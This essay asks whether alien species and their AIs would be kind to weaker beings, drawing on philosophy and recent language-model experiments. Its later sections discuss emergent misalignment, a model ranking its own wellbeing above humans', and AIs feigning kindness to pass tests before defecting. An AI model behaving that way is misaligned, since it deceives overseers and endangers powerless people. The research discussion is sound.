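It also matters whether the 1% refers to species or individuals. If one species in a hundred cares about outsiders and the rest are wholly indifferent, the sea-dwellers are probably indifferent. But if one individual in a hundred cares in every species, nearly all species could pass Christiano's test, because a small kind minority is enough.

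## Whether reasoning or bargaining leads different species to the same ethics

Visiting aliens might be kind because they had worked out that they ought to be. The reader who gave them at least a 50% chance of matching the wisest humans had something like this in mind. In a stronger version of the idea, every evolved intelligence faces the same ethical problem of how to live among others who want different things, and any species that thinks for long enough will find the one solution.

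If reasoning or bargaining led different species to the same ethics, the bullseye argument would fail even if human history was a series of accidents, because the argument assumes that nothing steers other histories towards the same value. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the general point in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight. A species might steer towards kindness by following an argument, by imagining itself in the place of the weak, or by striking a bargain with other species.

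### Whether argument widens concern

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1981 that reasoning is like an escalator, which can carry people further than they meant to go. For example, a hunter who wants to keep the best part of a kill won't persuade the others by saying "Because I want it," so she says whoever did the most work should eat first. When someone else does the most work the next week, she has to give way or admit she never meant it. Her principle also isn't limited to any family, tribe or species. People who defend their conduct like this find it harder and harder to explain why an outsider should count for less. Singer thought this had helped widen human concern from the family to the nation, to all of humanity and eventually to animals.

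None of this requires a human body. The sea-dwellers pool their knowledge, so they must have some practice of giving each other reasons, and that reasoning might lead them to the same ethics.

Darwin described creatures that might not arrive at the same ethics as ours. In 1871 he wrote that if people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees do, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought these people would still have a conscience but would feel guilty about different things.

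Henry Sidgwick, a philosopher whom Singer greatly admires, replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, since many human societies had controlled their populations by killing infant girls.

A superior bee could also reason well and keep killing her brothers. If someone asks her why they should die, she might answer that they eat the winter stores and do no work, and that any bee who does the same should die, including her. Her principle is general, and she accepts it even when it goes against her, which is all the hunter had to do. To stop killing, she would also have to think that a creature's wishes matter even when it contributes nothing, and she can be impartial without thinking that.

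Human history gives Singer some support. In 1822 the British Parliament outlawed cruelty to cattle, which could not have demanded this protection themselves. But in the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to protests, strikes and persuasion by the victims. Chickens can't do any of this, and weak agents are by definition in the same position. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, spread during a century in which many people's concern for other humans widened.

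In 2012, Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence, as Dale and Saad (2024) report in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Natural selection would make creatures favour themselves whether or not they had good reason to, but we wouldn't expect it to make them care about everyone equally. People who hold that ideal may therefore have reached it by reasoning, which other species can also do.

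The inference to other species is shaky because the ideal may not have come from reasoning. Feelings that evolved among neighbours can extend to strangers, as a reed warbler's parental care extends to a cuckoo chick, and missionaries can spread a doctrine that few of their converts would have worked out alone. If human benevolence arose in these ways, we can learn little from it about where reasoning leads.

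### Different starting points

In 2006, by contrast, the philosopher Sharon Street argued that natural selection did much to shape our most basic evaluations, such as the obvious-seeming one that we have reason to save our child's life. She argued that a different evolutionary past would have given us different ones. If we had evolved more like lions, for example, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants. Reflection doesn't remove this influence, because people test each of their values against other values with the same origin.

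Dale and Saad explain this kind of argument with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. On Street's view, natural selection is like the pill, because it favours whatever values help creatures reproduce, and knowing moral truths would not have helped them do so.

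Suppose humans took a pill that made them value kindness, and bees took one that made them value killing their brothers. Both species now have a reason to doubt their values, but doubt doesn't make them agree on ethics. If each discards every value its pill could have produced, they may agree only because neither has any values left, and if each keeps the values it can't bring itself to doubt, they still disagree. Street concluded that moral facts depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. If so, two species could reason without mistakes and arrive at different moral truths.

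Such arguments are extremely controversial, as Dale and Saad point out, and they differ in how much error they imply. Evolution may have given each species a roughly accurate view of morality, expressed in its own categories, so that our ethics and the sea-dwellers' are different, imperfect descriptions of the same moral truths. Street thought this would be a remarkable coincidence. Her opponents could reply that social life itself teaches some moral truths, but that would have to apply to the bees as well, since they are also social.

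Derek Parfit, a philosopher who believed in moral truths, hoped that people would eventually agree about morality. In 2011 he claimed that if everyone knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and had no distorting influences on their judgement, nearly all of them would have similar moral beliefs. He thought that if people would still disagree deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to believe that we can recognise moral truths.

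Parfit was writing about humans, and his conditions are hard to apply to other species. Growing up in a hive looks like a distorting influence to us, and bees may think the same of growing up in a family. Someone would have to identify the distortions without relying on either species' moral views. Otherwise the claim becomes true by definition, since we can always say that anyone who disagrees with us has a distorted view.

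### How far reflection brings minds together

MacAskill and Moorhouse asked whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, accurately work out what is good and want to bring it about. They doubted it, even for humans with superintelligent advisers. One of their reasons is that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so any agreement among them now doesn't show that they would agree after much more. Similarly, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will be near each other, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles.

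They pictured reflection as at least partly a random walk, and a simple model shows that it matters a great deal whether the walk is partly or entirely random. If two thinkers start at the same point and each takes one-metre steps in random directions, they are typically about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 1,400 metres apart after a million. If they also drift 1% of the way towards a shared point before each step, they stay about 10 metres apart however long they walk. Even if they start 10 kilometres apart, they are about this close after 1,000 steps.

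Even a weak influence is enough to lead different species to the same ethics, provided that it never stops and moves them all towards those ethics. Logic and facts have some influence of this kind, because members of any species can notice a contradiction or a false belief about what fish feel. But a bee who kills her brothers may not have made a mistake of logic or fact.

Agreement among humans today is poor evidence of a pull towards kindness. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and freedom, but largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. People also conform to avoid trouble. The Mormon Church practised polygamy, but under intense pressure from the United States government, its president announced a revelation against it in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Neither usefulness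 nor pressure would help the weak, who are of no use to a much stronger species and can't put pressure on it.

Moral progress is not much better as evidence. Past values have moved towards ours, but we would see the same pattern whatever values we had ended up with, so it doesn't show that history tends towards the right ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that history could have gone another way if, for example, China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War.

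However, they were asking whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which is a far more demanding target than kindness. People with different outlooks can agree on the first few improvements to make and disagree only much further down their lists. If "don't wipe out creatures that object" is near the top of many species' lists, those species could agree about that and little else.

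A contributor to an earlier forum discussion was more hopeful. He gave about a 75% chance that a fair share of possible minds, including ours, would approximately agree after reflection, though he counted agreement reached through bargaining as well as through argument. He imagined two societies, one that fundamentally values paperclips and one that fundamentally values staples. Both would probably forbid theft, because it interferes with making either. His deeper reason was that human morality seems to have outgrown its original purpose of producing more humans, so it may be becoming less specific to us.

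He considered three possible outcomes: individual humans might end up with different moralities (40%), humans might agree with each other but not with aliens (15%), or human morality might converge on something that some aliens would share (45%). He gave the second a low probability because it requires human minds to be especially similar to each other. But common descent would make them similar, since all humans inherit nearly the same brain from the same ancestors and no alien does. It would therefore not be surprising if humans agreed only with each other. Moving some of his probability to that outcome would considerably weaken the case that aliens would share our morality.

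### Knowing a moral truth without caring about it

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moral realists often expect advanced aliens to be good, much as they expect them to know that there are infinitely many primes. For that to happen, the aliens would have to discover the moral truths, and those truths would have to affect what they do.

Street's argument threatens the first step, but the second can fail even if the first succeeds. The sea-dwellers could prove beyond doubt that it is wrong to let a weaker species freeze, correct other people's mistakes in the proof, and predict exactly what a good person would do, yet still take the sunlight because they want it. Similarly, an atheist can know every rule of a religious diet and still eat whatever she likes.

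Some philosophers reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it. If they are right, the sea-dwellers haven't made a moral judgement and are only reporting what the word "wrong" applies to. But describing the sea-dwellers differently doesn't change what happens to the weaker species. The reply would help only if every intelligent being had to make sincere moral judgements, and nobody has shown that.

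MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish two ways of wanting to do good. A person may want to do some particular thing, such as help the poor, and believe that it is best, but she would keep doing it even if she learned that something else was better. Or she may want to do whatever is best, in which case a new argument can change what she does. Moral truths could guide a species only if enough of its members had the second kind of motive. It is easier to see why evolution would favor the first, since a mother who protects her young because they are hers will do it more reliably than one whose care depends on moral argument.

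Agreement does not require moral realism either. If similar pressures gave many species similar feelings, they could agree on how to treat the weak even if there were no moral facts. So we would learn little about how aliens would treat us by settling whether morality is objective.

### Imagining the roles reversed

A species that builds AI might have met a stronger species instead of a weaker one if its planet had formed a little later. It therefore seems to have a reason to want a general rule that the strong should spare the weak.

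The rule is a good deal for any species that doesn't yet know whether it will be the strong one or the weak one. The strong species gives up about one part in 2.2 billion of its star's output to leave a planet its sunlight, while the weak species could lose everything without the rule. If a species cares as much about surviving as about owning a whole star, it should want the rule whenever its chance of being the weak one is above about one in 2.2 billion.

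But a species that has another at its mercy already knows it is the stronger one, so it would use a little energy to spare the weaker species and get nothing in return.

Christiano discussed this kind of reasoning in a 2018 essay about which AIs humans could be content to leave in charge of the universe, even if they did not share human goals. He found the golden rule very compelling. He wanted to relieve the suffering of people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who could do little for him in return, largely because he would have wanted them to do the same in his place. He felt much the same about aliens, and would hesitate to let the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri.

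He suggested that our position towards an alien sort of AI might be similar, since we have all the power only because we got here first. He would find the argument extremely compelling if the AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we did. But he accepted that there are almost certainly differences, which left him very confused about the case. He also warned that greater intelligence does not necessarily bring greater moral value.

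The reasoning moves Christiano because he already thinks it matters what he would have wanted in the other position. An agent who doesn't think so can imagine that position just as vividly without being moved, as an angler can work out what a fish wants in order to choose bait.

Role reversal also leaves open who counts as someone we might have been. Carlsmith imagined aliens who decide that human minds lack the exact inner organisation they care about, so that we have something like consciousness but not the real thing. We would want them to be less particular, and he took this as a reason for us to be less particular about others. He thinks we should try to be agents that aliens would not dread having created. But a species that wants to exclude another creature can nearly always find a difference and insist that it could never have been in that creature's place.

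Christiano's essay also includes a much stranger scheme that could appeal to a species with no interest in fairness. A civilisation that sees a 10% risk of extinction from building its own AI would instead simulate a planet, wait for intelligent life to evolve there and hand its world over to the simulated species. If every civilisation did this, each would lose one world and gain another, and none would run the 10% risk. Christiano admitted that the idea was insane and that nobody could carry it out.

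The difficulty is that some civilisations would accept a world and never give one up. Say that 60 out of 100 are willing to hand theirs over. If the willing ones take the 10% risk instead, they can expect to keep 54 worlds. If they hand over to simulated species at random, 40% of their worlds go to unwilling species, and they end up with only 36. They do better than 54 only if they first test whether each simulated species would do the same for others. With a perfect test, all 60 worlds stay with willing species. But if more than one in six unwilling species can fake its way through, they should have taken the 10% risk. (The test must also exclude species that would hand over to just anyone, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, because giving them a world is no better than giving it away at random.)

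The test gives even a selfish species a reason to be generous, because it can't be sure it isn't in a simulation whose creators will give it a real world if it passes. Christiano thought this should matter even to an agent that considers only what its actions cause. But a species that is generous for this reason is doing it to pass the test. He noted that a lot depends on how accurately the testers can judge its intentions, and on whether it can look nice and defect later.

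Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he cared about aliens for their own sake or was following a policy that clever reasoning would recommend anyway. Someone who did both might count the same intuition twice and end up too nice. Christiano replied that the golden rule came to him before any such distinction. He agreed that the intuition would be weaker evidence about what he values if decision theory turned out to explain it. Likewise, if some of what looks like human kindness is really this sort of reasoning, that part is evidence that other reasoners would behave considerately, not that they would be kind.

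### Cooperation without contact

Species in distant galaxies may never be able to meet or signal each other, so none of them can reward or punish the others. Some people think they could still cooperate.

Suppose a sea-dwelling species controls many dry planets it has little use for. A tree-dwelling species in an unreachable galaxy wants forests to grow everywhere, even in places it will never see. If the sea-dwellers leave the forests standing, they lose 1 unit of what they value and the tree-dwellers gain 3. The tree-dwellers have the same choice about oceans.

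| | Tree-dwellers spare the oceans | Tree-dwellers use the oceans |
|---|---|---|
| **Sea-dwellers spare the forests** | Both gain 2 | Sea-dwellers lose 1, tree-dwellers gain 3 |
| **Sea-dwellers use the forests** | Sea-dwellers gain 3, tree-dwellers lose 1 | Both gain 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the tree-dwellers do, the sea-dwellers get 1 unit more by using the forests. If both species reason like this, each gets 0 when it could have had 2.

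The calculation changes if the two species think alike, because each one's decision is then evidence about the other's. Suppose the sea-dwellers believe the tree-dwellers are 90% likely to spare the oceans if the sea-dwellers spare the forests, and 10% likely if they don't. Sparing the forests gives the sea-dwellers an expected 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7 units, and using the forests gives them 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. They can't affect what the tree-dwellers do, but they should expect a better outcome if they cooperate.

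Many people accept this for someone playing against a near twin, but near twins rarely face each other in real life. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* adds that the universe may be large enough to contain a great many similar reasoners. Two decision theories support cooperating with them. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Under functional decision theory, it should choose as if settling what everyone with the same decision procedure will do. An agent that considers only the effects of its own act will still use the forests.

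Even for agents who accept the reasoning, it supports helping only if they think fairly alike. Let *d* be the difference that one species' cooperation makes to the other's chance of cooperating, *b* the gain from receiving help and *c* the loss from giving it. Helping is worthwhile if *d* is above *c*/*b*, which is Hamilton's rule with likeness of mind in place of relatedness. In the example, *d* is 0.8 and the threshold is 1/3. If the other species' chance of cooperating were 55% when the sea-dwellers cooperated and 45% when they didn't, *d* would be only 0.1 and the sea-dwellers should use the forests.

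Adding more species doesn't lower the threshold if each one spreads its help among all the others. With a thousand times as many species, a decision to help is evidence of a thousand times as many helpers, but each gives any one species a thousandth as much. The size of the universe matters because in a larger one, species are more likely to resemble each other closely, and there may be more to gain from species with very different resources.

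A weak species living near the sea-dwellers gets nothing directly from this bargaining. The sea-dwellers spare forests because a powerful species can spare oceans in return, and the weak have nothing comparable to offer. They benefit only if some of the powerful species care about them. If one in a thousand did, and the others gave that species' wishes a thousandth of the weight, the weak would get a billion times more than Christiano's lower threshold of one trillionth, even from species with no kindness.

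By the same arithmetic, cruel parties would also get a share. One commenter on Critch's essay (below) mentioned an argument that the parties would probably agree not to bring about the worst outcome by anyone's standards, since everyone has something to fear from that. Such an agreement might protect the parties themselves from cruelty, and might protect the weak if one of the parties took their side, but not otherwise.

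### Norms shared across civilisations

In *acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed that civilisations with no causal connection to each other could still share norms. Each would support the norms because it expects others who think about the matter to support them too. Critch thinks it is a mistake to start the analysis with trades between pairs of civilisations.

Critch answered that the two species could write out arguments about each other instead of each simulating the other simulating it, and so on without end. He cited a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* stand for "both species keep the norm". Suppose that both have a policy of keeping the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true.

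1. If *x* is true, then it is also true that a proof of *x* would be enough for *x*.
2. So anyone with a proof of *x* could turn it into a proof that a proof of *x* would be enough.
3. Under the policy, both species would then keep the norm, which makes *x* true.
4. A proof of *x* would therefore be enough for *x*.
5. Both species can work through these steps, so they can prove the statement in step 4, and this satisfies the condition in their policy.
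6. Both species keep the norm.

The proof works for any norm, even one that lets the strong take what they like, as long as both species have adopted the policy for that norm. So it shows how species could settle on a shared norm without contact, but not which norm they would settle on.

Critch thought different species would look for norms that stand out to everyone, and his main candidate was respect for boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skins, families have fences and countries have borders. A rule that visitors need permission to enter a home is much easier to imagine on another planet than a rule about following current fashions. The same norm would require aliens to get some form of consent from us before visiting Earth. He also argued that most species that exist want to go on existing, so they would be unlikely to agree on a rule against it.

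This fits the earlier point that leaving others alone is a fairly large target. But people can recognise a boundary without respecting it, as a burglar does with a fence. A sceptic replied that boundaries last because the people inside them can make serious trouble for anyone who breaks in.

Dai asked why civilisations would agree on norms when each could work out its own goals and merge them with everyone else's into a single goal. Critch answered that merging is risky, and that civilisations would first need boundaries to decide how to do it. For example, two species might divide one unit of resources to maximise the sum of their satisfaction. If one of them strengthens all its desires tenfold, it gets everything. If they maximise the product instead, the change makes no difference and each gets half.

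However, the product rule doesn't protect the weak. In the standard version, by the mathematician John Nash, a party's satisfaction counts only as far as it exceeds what the party could get without an agreement. A species that can take the whole unit by force gains nothing by agreeing, so it keeps the whole unit.

Commenters on Critch's essay raised a related problem about who the parties are. Dai thought many civilisations may have lost control to AIs they built by accident, in which case those AIs could make up most of this society. Another commenter expected aggressive expansion to be the norm, since the civilisations that grab the most resources have the most to trade with. A third, under another copy of *acausal normalcy*, argued that evidential cooperation implies a single best compromise morality, so a person's own values should have very little influence on what she does. This argument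 comes closest to the idea of one common solution. But the compromise would depend on what powerful civilisations happen to want, and if few of them cared about the weak, it would offer the weak little.

Critch claimed less than some of his readers did. He pointed out that humans don't automatically follow such norms, since they treat each other badly in many ways, and he strongly suspected AIs wouldn't either. He also left open whether a species would keep a norm as an end in itself or as a means to something else, and expected some of each.

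Christiano set bargaining aside when he wrote about kindness in 2023 because of that difference. He thought such trades were very relevant to whether an AI would kill everyone, but he compared an AI that spares us as part of a trade to Soares's ant-people, who leave humans alone because humans have power. A bargain could save us even if the other side had no kindness. It could also fail as soon as the terms changed, or if the stronger party had never accepted the unusual decision theory behind it.

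### Concern that nobody returns

Soares expected the ant-people to keep their treaty because two civilisations at the limits of technology cannot easily destroy each other, and both get more of what they want from trade than from a long war. In his story, humans still grow fond of the ants and draw cartoons in which the ants discover the meaning of friendship. The humans are charmed when the ants explain that evolution never gave them the mechanisms for sympathy that humans imagine they have.

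The ants have joined every bargain available to them, and they understand human ethics well enough to explain why they don't care about it. People would still want to be fair to them. Soares used this to show that human goodwill doesn't depend on being returned, and he took it as a sign that such concern is a human trait rather than one every mind must share.

His own explanation of the widening circle was that people had noticed and encouraged virtues they already had, so he did not expect our distant descendants to be cruel to aliens, even those too weak to fight. Reflection can widen concern in this way only if a species has some to begin with. The sea-dwellers might have a little, left over from trading favours, and several centuries of argument could make it grow. An ant-person who read the same books might have no concern for them to strengthen.

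If Soares is right, learning that every other species in the universe was like the ants would give us no reason to care less about them.

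## Whether the inference carries over from evolved species to their AI

The only kind minds anyone has observed are evolved ones. Laplace's rule lets us use one kind species to estimate whether the next will be kind because both belong to the group of evolved species. The sea-dwellers' AI is outside that group because engineers made it, and it has no ancestors that raised young or traded favours. So even someone who is certain that most evolved species are kind needs a further reason to expect their AI to be kind.

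In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider universal concern much more likely to be found in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI that grew by solving artificial problems and predicting human text.

### Reasons to expect a break

Apes could use their own brains as a template for each other's, which may be why people wince at someone else's pain, but an AI starts with no such template. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI can't discover that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own, because it has neither toes nor nerves that signal pain. It has to model people from scratch, as something unlike itself. Soares added that several separate parts of an AI might together do what pain does in us, in which case picturing a person's pain would trigger nothing similar in the AI. He offered this as one way a different mind might respond differently to the same training,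 and did not claim that AIs would certainly lack empathy.

The argument is weaker for the AI that humans are building. Most of today's leading systems are built from language models, networks that learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of human writing. Such a network spends much of its training predicting what frightened or grieving people will write next, and later uses the same machinery to produce its own replies. Its model of people may therefore overlap with its model of itself, though nobody knows whether the overlap includes anything like wincing.

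Another reason to expect the inference to fail is that an AI can achieve without kindness what our ancestors achieved with it, much as vehicles can move without flesh. For example, an AI that needs partners could win their trust by letting them inspect its code. If Anyone Builds It's *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* goes further and doubts that even a second run of primate evolution would reliably produce kindness. If that doubt is right, evolved aliens are less likely to be kind too, so it doesn't help explain why AIs would be less kind than the aliens that built them.

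The only argument Christiano found compelling concerns timing. After our ancestors became clever, natural selection had little time to cut back their feelings, but developers keep training an AI after it has become clever. If calculating when help is worthwhile works better than a general urge to help, training can replace the urge with the calculation.

He thought the argument fails unless kindness is a competitive disadvantage in the situations developers train the AI on. He agreed that an AI would stop being kind if its developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

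Whether training penalises kindness matters because even a small penalty compounds. Suppose kind responses do slightly worse than calculating ones, so that each training step multiplies the odds of a kind response by 0.999. After 10,000 steps, the odds have fallen by a factor of about 22,000. If kind responses do equally well, the odds don't change, however long training lasts. Rewarding an AI for winning negotiations penalises every concession it makes out of concern for the other side, but rewarding it for patient answers to customers may not penalise kindness at all.

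### The mirror argument

Christiano also imagined the same conversation among AIs, in which minds produced by machine learning discuss whether evolved life could ever be kind and find the idea stupid. They could point out that natural selection rewards leaving descendants and that most animals live by eating other living things. AIs, by contrast, learn by closely imitating humans, who are known to be kind. Being kind to humans is also a very good strategy for an AI in training, and the people around it strongly expect it to appear kind. The AIs' argument would be persuasive but wrong, because humans evolved and can be kind.

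Christiano was arguing against Yudkowsky, who accepts that fairly weak pressures left humans with a kindness that extends far beyond the conditions in which it evolved. Yudkowsky expects the pressures on AI, which look stronger, to produce something as different from kindness as ice cream is from anything our ancestors ate. Christiano saw no reason to treat the two cases so differently. He thought the arguments could lower the estimate for AI to about 50% or somewhat less, but that roughly 0% "seems like a joke".

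The forum essay *the selfish machine* quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun as saying that AI systems did not go through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. This gives us less reason to fear that an AI would be spiteful or hungry for power. But an AI without our vices could still be indifferent to us, and would have missed whatever natural selection did to make humans kind.

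The mirror argument shows that a list of differences between evolution and training can't settle the question, because either side can write one. But the imaginary machines could correct their mistake by looking at humans, while we can't check our own conclusion that way because we have no AI with power over its makers to observe.

Imitation also copies traits other than kindness. A participant in the 2024 discussion noted that human history includes both Buddha and Stalin, and that an AI that can imitate anyone could behave like either. Another thought that a network trained only to predict text shows about the same range of kindness as the internet, and that further training for helpful and harmless answers seems to make it kinder. He guessed that an AI built on such a network would by default have kindness of about the same order of magnitude as humans, who set up nature reserves.

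If AIs do learn kindness by imitation, whether an AI is kind depends on its makers. If the sea-dwellers had never written about helping anyone, their AI would find little kindness to copy. Even kind makers might fail to pass the trait on. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects the hope of raising an AI like a child. It argues that human culture shaped people by acting on human brains, and that another kind of mind would react differently to the same lessons.

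### Kindness displayed and kindness held

An AI that developers reward for seeming kind could learn to care about people, or it could learn what its developers like to see. A con artist, for example, can know what will comfort a widow without caring about her. One participant in the 2024 discussion argued that a superintelligent AI would necessarily have a deep and correct understanding of kindness, and could use that understanding for any goal. He put the chance that the first such systems would have no kindness at all at about 90%, though he called the figure mostly a made-up guess. He also thought present systems provide little evidence either way.

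Experiments can show understanding without concern. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested whether language models recognise statements that discriminate against animals, and whether they judge those statements to be wrong. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, recognised 89% of them and condemned 42.6%. Across the models, condemnation was least common for the use of animals for meat, at 28%, and most common for fur, at 49%. Many people would answer similarly, so the gap may only show that the models have learned ordinary human opinions.

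Kindness to users is especially hard to interpret, because developers can retrain or switch off any model that treats people badly. People are therefore not yet weak agents relative to an AI. Animals come closer, because they cannot rate a chatbot's answers.

### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a score to each outcome and checked how well the scores predicted the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. Their preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) less than 1% of the time. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

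GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These biases are alarming in a system that might one day make such decisions, but they are compatible with slight kindness, since the model still gave weight to the lives it ranked lower. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar rankings, probably because the models learn from much of the same text, so 23 models with similar values are far from 23 independent examples.

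A model gives up nothing by choosing between A and B in a questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They gave seven models writing tasks framed as a competition and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcomes included saving the lives of animals of various species. A panel of other language models then compared 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each entry.

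Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because simply urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. In three of the four subject areas, both outcomes saved lives, so an agent that cared a little about everyone might have worked equally hard for either. But the models did no better for a highly ranked outcome than for no outcome at all. Zhou and Ackerman concluded that consistent preferences in a questionnaire are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

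Other researchers have reached similar results by different methods. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their decisions under uncertainty. The inferred preferences predicted later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work in which different models stated almost identical values, but their behavior often departed from those values.

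### Concern for animals in what models do

Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, tested behaviour directly by giving ten models a travel agent's tools and requests from enthusiastic customers who never mentioned animals. In one of the thirteen scenarios, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral roof. An agent that booked at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the worst two avoided it 19% of the time.

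The result is weaker evidence of indifference to animals than it seems, because the researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to each request. A model could care somewhat about bulls and still book the bullfight because the customer seemed to want it. An agent that gave animals a millionth of the weight it gave its customer would do so nearly every time. To detect kindness that slight, researchers would need options that suit the customer equally well, so that even a tiny concern would decide the choice.

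When Brazilek and colleagues told the models that they worked for a company that values people, animals and places, the rate of harmless bookings rose by between 17 and 77 percentage points. The models can evidently recognise harm to animals, but they mostly don't avoid it without a sentence about company values. They also did better where the public has heard more about the cruelty. They avoided swimming with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time and a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time. This suggests that the models absorb human worries about particular activities more than they weigh what the animals want, though people's own concern also depends on publicity.

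Developers could try to teach concern for animals deliberately. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small language model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, while a model they had trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40%. The documents never mentioned humans, but the model also showed more compassion towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density. This is some evidence that compassion taught towards one group of weak beings can extend to another.

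The advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of ordinary training unrelated to animals, when the first model had fallen to 52% and the other had risen to the same level. The comparison between the two methods is rough because another AI graded the answers and the first model had seen far more text about compassion.

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, asked which kinds of later training reduce compassion. They started with a similar model that scored 60.2% on 30 questions about animals. Training on general helpfulness cut its score to 35.7%. Training on code raised it to 65.2%, but that change was not statistically significant.

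This bears on Christiano's condition. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training creates pressure to agree with users, who seldom ask for concern about animals and may not welcome it. If so, training can put kindness at a disadvantage even though nobody set out to penalise it. The score on code suggests that further training doesn't by itself erode kindness. But the test measures what the model writes, and a model may leave animals out only because it has learned to answer just the question asked.

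### How narrow training spreads

A model's values can also change when developers train it on something that seems unrelated. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, could behave badly in many other areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised a large Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%. The researchers then took a pattern of activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the retrained one, which lowered the rate to between 21% and 24%.

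The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested twelve openly available models, collecting over a million answers in all. Only two of the twelve showed it consistently across repeated training runs. Larger models were more likely to show it. In tests with medical data, stopping the training earlier prevented the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

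If good conduct were a single bundle inside a network, a little training in kindness might bring the rest with it, and a little training in malice might destroy it all. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against such a bundle. How far bad behaviour spread depended on the training data, and no general direction of misalignment carried over from one model to another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the reasons for the spread are still in dispute, and warns that a single misalignment rate hides which kinds of bad behaviour a model has learned. These experiments show that a model's good behaviour can be fragile. They don't measure how much a model would give up for powerless beings, so they don't show whether slight kindness would survive the same training.

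### Competition among AIs

A kind AI might still lose out to others that aren't kind. *The selfish machine* contrasts LeCun's view with the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks thinks natural selection may come to dominate AI development as companies and AIs compete, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

A participant in the 2024 discussion thought that tiny amounts of concern for humans were especially vulnerable. He argued that AIs will build other AIs, that the ones best at seizing resources will spread, and that caring about humans doesn't help an AI do that. He thought the outcome could be different if AIs learned to coordinate early enough, or if one got far ahead of the rest.

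A tiny degree of kindness is probably too small a handicap in itself for selection to have much effect. Suppose two AIs grow at the same rate, except that one devotes a millionth of its growth to the weak. After 266 doublings, enough to turn one atom into as many atoms as the observable universe contains, the kind AI would be only about 0.02% smaller than its rival.

Timing is the greater problem. If competing AIs double their resources every month, one that falls a month behind by sparing Earth, the delay Christiano allowed for, stays half the size of its rivals. A patient AI could avoid this by competing ruthlessly now and being kind later, but that would help the sea-dwellers only if they were still alive. Another participant argued that even working out how much sunlight to spare would probably use more resources than the sunlight was worth to an AI.

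Competition also shaped our ancestors, who became somewhat generous to strangers, perhaps because they couldn't tell which ones they would meet again. AIs that can read each other's code might be much less uncertain about this. They could then cooperate reliably with useful partners and never develop the habit of helping anyone else.

### From the species question to the machine question

We can combine the answers to the two questions in one formula. Let *s* be the chance that a builder species is kind, and *t* the chance that a kind species passes kindness on to its AI. Let *o* be the chance that an AI that has not inherited kindness becomes kind in some other way. The chance that the AI is kind is then *st* + (1 − *st*)*o*.

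| Species is kind (*s*) | Kindness passes to the AI (*t*) | AI becomes kind by its own route (*o*) | AI is kind |
|---|---|---|---|
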